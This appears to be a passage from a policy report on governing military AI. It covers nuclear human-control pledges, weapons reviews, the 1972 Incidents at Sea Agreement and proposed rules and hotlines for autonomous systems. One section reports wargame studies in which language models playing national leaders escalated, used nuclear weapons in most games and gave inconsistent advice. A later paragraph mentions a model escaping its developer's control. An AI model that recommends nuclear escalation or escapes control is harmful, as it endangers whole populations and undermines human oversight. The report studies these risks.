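Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but judged it inadequate for the ethical, legal and security risks. The officials who approve a weapon answer to the same secretary as those who want to buy it. The lawyers may be independent-minded, but they cannot appeal to anyone outside the government. These problems are worse in wartime, when commanders press for rapid updates and the urgent-need waiver is easiest to justify.

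A government can also reverse its own rules more easily than it can leave a treaty. Estonia had to notify other states and wait six months before it could leave the mine ban treaty. An American president needed only a memorandum to order a new policy on autonomous weapons, and other countries have no right to see the result. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo than a directive, and reports of waivers and failures would help legislators oversee the reviews. But legislators would be acting on behalf of Americans, and a rival government would still have little more reason to believe that American weapons had passed a serious review.

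## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the narrowest limit on military AI that the major powers have accepted, because it forbids only letting a machine make that decision. It also depends less on trust than a national weapons review does. A rival can't know whether the Pentagon tested a drone properly, but can easily believe that an American president doesn't want software to start a nuclear war.

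### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Leaders learn of an attack, choose a response and send orders through a network of sensors, headquarters and radio links known as nuclear command, control and communications. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes possible uses for AI throughout this network and in the missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) adds planning and predicting equipment faults, two uses that could make nuclear forces safer and more efficient.

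Governments have used two main wordings for human control over nuclear weapons. The narrower wording covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wider one requires human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. The table gives a plain reading of both.

| Stage | What AI might do | Narrower wording | Wider wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Find signs of a missile launch in sensor data | Not covered | A human must take part |
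| Analysis | Assess what a rival intends | Not covered | A human must take part if the result is critical |
| Planning | Draft and rank possible responses | Not covered | A human must take part if the result is critical |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Communication | Route orders around damaged links | Not covered | A human must take part if the step is critical |
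| Launch | Carry out the order | Unclear | A human must take part |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Not covered | Not covered |

Even the wider wording allows an algorithm to search early-warning sensor data, as long as a person has some part in what happens next. Neither wording covers conventional forces, although Su and colleagues warn that AI could help conventional missiles find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers. A government that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to use them early, and it could do so with humans in charge at every stage.

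### How seven governments came to say it

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. Two months later, Britain, France and the United States introduced the wider wording in a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these and later statements.

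The United States included the wider wording in the February 2023 draft of its political declaration on military AI, but had removed it by the international launch that November. According to Su and colleagues, consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in the blueprint that governments endorsed at the 2024 summit in Seoul, with the support of four nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States.

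China did not endorse the Seoul text. But in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording was narrower than Seoul's, so China accepted a limit on the final decision but not on the analysis behind it. In a white paper a year later, the Chinese government wrote that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

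American policy has survived a change of president. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That covers execution but not the information a president receives. The Trump administration went further in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for both informing and executing such decisions. A month later President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, so his administration evidently did not object to the nuclear pledge as it did to other Biden-era policies.

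India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge its arsenal, and North Korea are the two nuclear-armed states that haven't endorsed it.

Russia took longer to address nuclear weapons specifically. Su and colleagues write that it was reportedly reluctant to discuss an American proposal for a shared commitment by the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it considered human control an important constraint on AI-enabled weapons, and that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. It also opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "reliability" in international agreements, because international law doesn't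 clearly define them. Two years later, its diplomats helped to remove "predictability" and "reliability" from the Geneva report on autonomous weapons.

Russia is more specific in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. It says, in an unofficial translation, that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders. This describes Russian practice, and Russia still hasn't joined the others in a common text. But it is close enough to the American statement that the two governments no longer disagree publicly about the principle.

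### The General Assembly asks for more

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on Mexico's more demanding version, with 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state therefore voted in favour.

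Five of the states that voted against the resolution or abstained had signed or issued pledges with similar wording, and two more would do so within months. The resolution, however, contains more than those pledges. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of entire command and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, to affirm that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they ensure human control.

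Each addition affects something that nuclear powers want to protect. A published policy on command systems could help an enemy plan an attack on those systems, although the resolution allows exceptions for national security. Israel could hardly publish a doctrine for weapons it doesn't acknowledge. Russia had already objected to undefined terms, and "oversight" is no better defined than the terms it listed. The preamble also describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence are unlikely to welcome. These features probably explain the votes better than any desire to automate nuclear launches.

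The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. The sponsors would find it hard to win the nuclear powers' support without dropping the provisions that would give other countries new information.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after their governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The meeting's best-known result comes from a CNBC television interview on 20 November, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back in Washington, said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

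Trump's account was vaguer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader than Bessent's and doesn't single out military decisions. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement Bessent described in any written statement released after the talks.

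Bessent also described two different rules. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Trump administration prefers the term "superintelligence", or SI, for advanced AI. The first rule might forbid a drone that chooses which tank to attack, which the Pentagon's 2023 directive allows after senior approval. The second would probably permit it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

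A nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, so Shenzhen at least didn't weaken the position that Biden and Xi took in Lima. But only an American official has stated the Shenzhen wording, so nobody can hold China to it. The Lima sentence is more useful because both governments published it, which let other countries quote it back to them, as the General Assembly did a year later.

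### Language models in simulated crises

None of these governments proposes letting a language model decide on a nuclear strike. But officials may well use these models to summarise intelligence or compare options, so researchers have tested what the models recommend under pressure.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

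Newer models went much further in a tournament that Payne (2026) ran for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

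At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only about a quarter of the time.

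GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. It used them in every game that ended at a fixed turn and won three quarters of those games. In games without a deadline, it rarely used them and lost every game against the other models, so testing it only under those conditions would have made it look cautious.

Payne's figures exaggerate the danger in some ways. The games rewarded victory, and some prompts told a player that its opportunity might not come again. The software also replaced some moves with more aggressive ones to imitate accidents, which happened in 86 per cent of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war. No human experts played the same games, so the results can't show whether people would have been more restrained.

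The largest test so far had more reassuring results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model recommended nuclear threats more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of its answers.

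GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because each game gives the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. A game in Payne's tournament had about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47 per cent. That is half of Payne's figure, even though a 2 per cent rate looks reassuring in a single answer. Deadlines, hostile opponents and the reward for winning probably account for much of the rest.

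For an adviser, inconsistency may be a worse fault than aggression. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

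This design was limited too, because the models couldn't ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message, and four of the five choices involved force. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either. Both studies tested versions of models that their developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about any system that a nuclear command might use now. The results do show that the format of a test can matter as much as the model, which makes it harder to certify a model.

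### A few minutes and one screen

A president could keep the pledge that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons even if an algorithm determined the outcome. This would happen if an early-warning algorithm reported an incoming attack and the president, with ten minutes to decide and no way to question the report, ordered retaliation because of it.

Invented numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose the algorithm detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000. Suppose also that during a crisis the chance of a real attack in any given hour is 1 in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

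(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent

The alarm is therefore false ten times out of eleven, even though its makers could truthfully call the system 99.9 per cent accurate in quiet hours. If a second sensor of the same quality makes unrelated errors and also reports an attack, the probability of a real attack rises to 99 per cent. But if one algorithm processes the data from both sensors, the second alarm may repeat the first mistake, and the probability could remain near 9 per cent even though the screen would look the same.

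Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet computer warning of an American attack in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. That expectation didn't come from the computer. An officer whose intelligence summary, threat assessment and list of responses all come from the same AI system may have no independent expectation to check them against.

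Better software could help. If the algorithm gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 hours, a single alarm would mean a real attack about 91 per cent of the time. But its operators would have to run it continuously for some 34 years without a false alarm to show that reliability with 95 per cent confidence, so they would have to depend on simulated attacks instead. Even if the system were reliable, operators who distrusted it might dismiss a correct warning, as Su and colleagues warn.

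In the 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This commitment doesn't mention AI, and it has attracted much less attention than the sentence on human control that comes a little later in the paper. It is still the most useful answer to this problem, because a leader with an hour and an independent radar report has more control than one with five minutes and a guarantee that no machine will launch the weapons.

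### One sentence or a list of limits

In a paper for SIPRI, Su and colleagues say they want governments to go beyond the "human in the loop", and they propose two levels of rules. All nine nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle. They would then identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most, such as a particular part of the command network or a type of missile, and agree on specific limits for each. National rules would cover other technology that affects nuclear forces, including missile defence and the sensors that track submarines.

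They argue that the general principle of human control leaves too much open. Nuclear-armed states have different procedures for authorising a launch, and some keep them secret, so "human control" could describe very different arrangements. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that governments still have no shared definitions. A system with a human "in the loop" can't act until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. If an officer is too overwhelmed to respond during a ten-minute crisis, the first arrangement could prevent a launch and the second could permit it.

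The case for a simple rule is that it is easier to agree on, and recent diplomacy supports this. Seven nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of the short sentence, while none voted for the longer resolution. The American declaration in 2023 left out even the phrase about "informing and executing". A detailed list would also require governments to discuss what is in their command systems, which they are least willing to do with their most important rivals. Su and colleagues largely accept this. They expect nuclear powers to tolerate, for some years, only measures against misunderstanding and accidental use, because these require no change in strategy or weapons.

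Because the pledge is easy to accept, it may change very little. No government has announced that it cancelled an AI project because of it. The seven statements don't show that these governments mean the same thing by "control". Defining the term would be a sensible next step, since two states could agree that a human must actively approve a launch without revealing how their networks work. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

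Lin recommends that governments also adopt stricter limits on their own, because an international agreement would be so hard to verify. For example, a state could require warnings from two independent kinds of sensor before its officers present a retaliation option, and keep AI out of at least one of the two. This would protect the state from its own mistakes even if its rivals did not do the same.

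### Why a government might keep the pledge unwatched

Most arms control requires states to give up something they want, but leaders of nuclear powers already want to control their own weapons. An unauthorised launch could destroy their country and would end their authority over their most important decision. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs monitoring because a state can gain from cheating secretly. If a government gains nothing by handing the launch decision to software, a deal to keep that decision in human hands requires no transparency and holds without inspectors.

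Human control is most vulnerable when a government fears a surprise attack on its leaders. If they died before they could respond, their missiles would be useless, so a machine that could retaliate by itself might look attractive. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which leaders could activate in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a small crew in a protected bunker could order a launch. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew.

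Perimeter supports both sides of the argument. Even a government terrified of a first strike didn't give the final decision to a machine. But it went a long way toward doing so, and a state with a small arsenal and vulnerable leaders could go further. Su and colleagues expect that states that feel at a strategic disadvantage may accept more risk from AI.

Automating a nuclear threat may also make it more credible, because nobody can lose their nerve and cancel it. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that appear to support this. But a government could gain this advantage only by telling its enemy about the system, which would reveal that it had broken the pledge. A secret system would ensure retaliation without deterring anyone, so the incentive to cheat secretly is smaller than it first seems.

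### What a rival could see

A rival could see very little of a secret violation, because AI doesn't necessarily change how a missile or a command post looks from outside. Su and colleagues consider the access needed for verification practically impossible to obtain in nuclear forces, even between states that cooperate. An inspector would have to establish whether a person took part and how far the software had shaped that person's decision. Western governments struggled to understand even Perimeter, a Soviet system that used special rockets to transmit launch orders, and it became widely known in the West only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

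Public evidence is easier to find but weaker. The United States has a law on human action in nuclear decisions, and a foreign government would notice if Congress repealed it. It could also watch for changes in official wording, such as a promise of human "oversight" replacing an earlier promise of a human decision. Budgets, speeches and military exercises may reveal a greater reliance on automated warning. This evidence shows only what a government wants others to believe, unless a parliament or a free press can check it.

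States could provide better evidence without opening their networks. They could describe which kinds of decision need a person's active approval, or exchange the results of tests for false alarms. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines and joint data centres for the longer term. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build such a centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share warnings of missile launches, but they never opened it.

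War would put the most pressure on the pledge, because attacks on headquarters and radio links could cut leaders off from their forces. A government could respond by authorizing more officers to launch, which would keep humans in control but increase the number who could start a nuclear war. Britain already prepares for the loss of its leaders without relying on a machine, by having each prime minister write a letter to the captain of every missile submarine saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The pledge would stop Britain from replacing the captain with software, but it doesn't limit what a prime minister may write in the letter.

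## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for encounters between AI systems

When armed forces meet, each side can watch how the other behaves, but nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this kind of observation in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricts how their ships and aircraft may manoeuvre near each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. Both navies could therefore keep their equipment secret.

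The American and Soviet navies harassed each other in the 1960s. Captains bumped rival ships, and pilots flew low over them and practised attacks. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea in May 1968 after flying close to the American carrier Essex several times, killing the whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably both sides' strongest motive for negotiating. A Soviet interpreter said privately that Soviet naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity and skill to operate so close to American ships.

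### What the two navies promised

Under the agreement, ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other. They may not hinder the other side's formations, or manoeuvre in formation through busy shipping lanes. They must use standard signals when in sight of each other and warn nearby ships when submarines are exercising. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

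The agreement allows a surveillance ship to follow a rival as long as it avoids "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*). The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, which would have been easier to judge, but the Americans refused because it could have kept their ships and aircraft too far away. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct and a promise that they could return to the question.

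The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. A rule about the distance between two submarines would have been hard to apply without revealing their positions. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states accept monitoring only where it doesn't expose too much.

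Other countries copied the idea. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union added an *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which the United Nations published in 1990. The activities it covers include dangerous uses of lasers and interference with command networks.

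### A yearly meeting instead of a court

When a captain reports a violation, the captain's navy complains through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Officers from both sides then discuss the incidents at an annual review. No third party judges who was right, and neither navy can impose a penalty on the other.

Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, shows how the agreement worked when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet exercises. The US Navy counted six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The Navy's chief considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the review existed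 to deal with violations like these. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Hospitality for Soviet delegations to the United States also became more modest, going from tours of New York and Newport in 1979 to a visit to a home and garden store in Virginia in 1981.

The review meetings changed some practices on both sides. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Department of Defense records one with Russia in July 2017, three years after the annexation of Crimea.

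### Fewer incidents, for several possible reasons

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to Bogart's review of the same name. The book ends in 2016, so this is about seven a year. The two counts probably define incidents differently, so it is risky to infer a trend from them.

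It is also hard to show that the agreement caused the decline. Incidents had dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, without any agreement, and then rose again in 1970. The signing coincided with a thaw in relations. Soviet surveillance ships and aircraft had also begun to operate near American coasts and fleets, so both sides now had vulnerable crews and a reason for restraint.

The stronger evidence comes from periods of tension. According to Pedrozo, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, without a serious incident. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, although détente had ended years before. He was building up the navy to fight the Soviet Union, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

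The agreement did not help when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had the right to be where it was. In 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans had sailed there to challenge a rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Eighteen months later the Soviet Union dropped the rule.

### When one side wants the danger

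The United States and China have never settled a similar dispute over American surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. China considers the surveillance hostile and illegal, while the United States considers it lawful and routine.

The United States and China have several arrangements for safety at sea. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks on maritime safety, though it has no detailed rules of conduct. A regional code for unplanned encounters is voluntary, while the international collision rules bind both countries. But in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In 2009 two cargo ships tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship Impeccable, then stopped in its path. The two governments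 agreed on further rules of behaviour in 2014, yet air and naval incidents continued, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, a Washington research centre.

Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have prevented the earlier incidents. Safety rules do little to restrain a government that creates danger deliberately, and China harassed American ships and aircraft to make surveillance riskier and more costly. It thought it could control the danger of escalation.

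Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, opposed a US-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly because much of the harassment came from fisheries patrols, cargo ships and trawlers, which a deal between navies would not cover. The same loophole could appear with drones if a government let a fisheries agency or a private company operate them. Pedrozo also feared that a deal would wrongly treat China's navy as the equal of America's. That objection is weaker now that China has more warships than any other country.

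### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS still sees the 1972 agreement as a model for AI and proposes exploring an "international autonomous incidents agreement". A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", whereas software follows its program even when circumstances have changed. Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its radio link, and if it does something alarming, the other side may not know whether anyone intended it.

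The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and covers only manned aircraft, so it doesn't provide rules for encounters between uncrewed AI systems. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. Russia could argue that the agreement did not protect the drone.

A new agreement could cover the behaviour of uncrewed ships, aircraft and ground vehicles. Its great advantage is that rivals could observe a drone's behaviour without reading its code. CNAS prefers rules that a country would hurt itself by breaking. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. A government could also announce on its own that its drones will fire only if fired on first. If every country did this, their drones would not fire on one another.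 But keeping this promise depends on software that can recognise an attack, and the drones in Altmann and Sauer's imagined swarms could not do so reliably.

States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or radio signals, but this proposal has drawbacks too. Levels of autonomy are hard to define, a vehicle may change modes during a mission, and even trained operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. Owners might also use false markings to mislead a rival. A light that means only "nobody is aboard" would be simpler, and the other side could often check that claim through binoculars.

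Governments could also keep autonomous vehicles out of certain areas, such as airliner routes, demilitarised zones or waters that two countries claim. A rival can easily detect a breach, but a government may worry that withdrawing its drones will look like giving up its claim. CNAS expects such zones to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have ways to keep their forces apart. The 1989 agreement set a precedent by letting the superpowers designate "special caution areas".

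Under another proposal, states would share standards for testing military AI, or describe their test procedures without revealing what a weapon can do. Better testing could help a rival build better weapons, and CNAS leaves each government to weigh that risk against the danger of a rival's accidents. The balance depends largely on the kind of test, because help with preventing false alarms makes a drone safer for everyone near it, while help with finding camouflaged tanks mainly benefits the drone's owner.

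Governments could notify each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas and set up a hotline for questions. In 2020, Chinese Senior Colonel Zhou Bo recommended confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. The field was very small when Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study an autonomous incidents agreement. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one workshop participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

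### A drone boat behind a frigate

Suppose an uncrewed surveillance boat follows a rival's frigate across the open sea. The frigate's officers cannot tell whether software or a remote operator is steering it. But they can use radar, cameras and a radio to judge the boat's compliance with most of the rules an agreement might contain.

| Possible rule | What the frigate can record | What remains hidden |
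|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance and do not cross the bow | Distance, course and speed | Who or what chose the course |
| Show a light that means nobody is aboard | The light and the empty deck | Whether somebody is steering by radio |
| Answer standard signals | Whether a reply comes, and how quickly | Whether a person wrote it |
| Do not aim weapons or targeting radar | A launcher's direction and radar emissions | Whether cameras are tracking the frigate |
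| Stay out of declared areas | The boat's position | Whether an error or an order took it there |
| Give notice of dangerous trials | Whether the owner issued a warning | The purpose of the trial |

The 1972 agreement leaves captains to judge what "well clear" means, but negotiators could calculate a minimum distance for uncrewed boats. Suppose a boat can travel at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute, and a frigate's officers need two minutes to call it, wait for an answer and decide whether it is attacking. If the frigate were stationary, the boat would have to stay at least one nautical mile away to give them that time. At 400 metres they would have 26 seconds, and might feel forced to leave the decision to an automatic gun. A minimum distance that applied only to uncrewed boats would let crewed surveillance ships come closer, which would meet part of the American objection from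 1972.

Suppose the boat cuts across the frigate's path at 150 metres while the frigate is launching a helicopter. This breaks the rules whether the cause was a software fault, an operator's mistake or an order. The frigate's government can send the radar track and video through its naval attaché and ask for an explanation. The boat's owner can keep the code secret but has to stop the behaviour. To discourage false excuses, the agreement should hold the owner equally responsible whatever the cause.

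After an incident, a navy can retrain a reckless captain, but the rest of the fleet may not learn from the episode. A software update could correct every boat at once. Until then, every boat with the same program might make the same mistake, so a yearly review would be too slow for such faults. Neither updates nor reviews would help the frigate's crew predict whether the boat will open fire an hour later, even if it has behaved perfectly all day.

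### The channel for AI incidents

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline between rivals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes that month's talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although their officials had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

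After Trump and Xi's summit that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The matching statements make this commitment firmer than the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

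The channel's purpose is still vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent said the channel was for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents (*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By early December neither government had publicly reported using it.

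Bessent's emphasis on advanced models suggests that the channel is meant mainly for events such as a model escaping its developer's control. The armed forces might handle a collision between drones instead. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Someone will have to decide which channel handles a military AI accident before one happens. This work may not depend on wider agreement about AI, because a hotline does not require either country to regulate anything. The two presidents remained far apart on AI in November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

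A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. China had already cancelled maritime safety talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives. By contrast, Austin spoke to Russia's defence minister the day after the Reaper collision, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. The American navy likewise went to Moscow for the 1980 meeting because it most needed to meet during a crisis.

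More technology would not have made Beijing take the call in 2023. Letting duty officers handle routine messages might help, since they could report a drone fault without a minister's approval. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour, so both sides know the line works and somebody is listening. A government could still order its officers not to answer, but it would then be clear that the silence was a political choice.

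### Protection for provocateurs

One objection to such agreements is that they make provocation safer. In *Beyond Competition*, the Chinese historian Zhang argues that the 1972 agreement only changed the form of the superpowers' confrontation and did not ease tension between them. Drones may strengthen this objection because no crew is at risk. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision may have prevented a war, but it also suggested that attacking a drone is a fairly low-risk way to challenge a rival. If an agreement also protected drones, governments might send them on patrols too dangerous for a crew.

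Rival navies would have watched each other with or without the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was not meant to end their rivalry. Even a rule that fails to prevent a confrontation can limit the harm. China and India had agreements restricting the use of firearms near their disputed border. In 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the death toll.

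Critics also suspect that governments would sign such rules for show. CNAS accepts that public principles are unconvincing when a state's actions contradict them. An article in Lawfare argues that lying is easier without agreed rules, because other governments lack the language for "naming and shaming". Compliance with rules on visible conduct is also harder to fake than compliance with declarations about responsible AI, since a few months of patrols would show whether a country's drones keep their distance. If a government did sign for show, its rivals would have given up no weapons in exchange. Shame has less effect on a government that believes it is defending its own waters, as China's conduct since 2001 suggests.

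Such rules are meant for peacetime. Once two countries are at war, aiming a missile at an enemy warship is lawful, and nobody expects notice of a dangerous manoeuvre. But rules for drones could matter again when the fighting is due to end. In January 1815 American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators signed a peace treaty, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. A drone without a radio link could likewise keep attacking after a ceasefire. An agreement could require every autonomous weapon to stop attacking after a fixed number of hours unless a commander renews its orders. Each side would find out soon after a ceasefire began whether the other had kept that rule.

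## Proposals to verify limits without reading code

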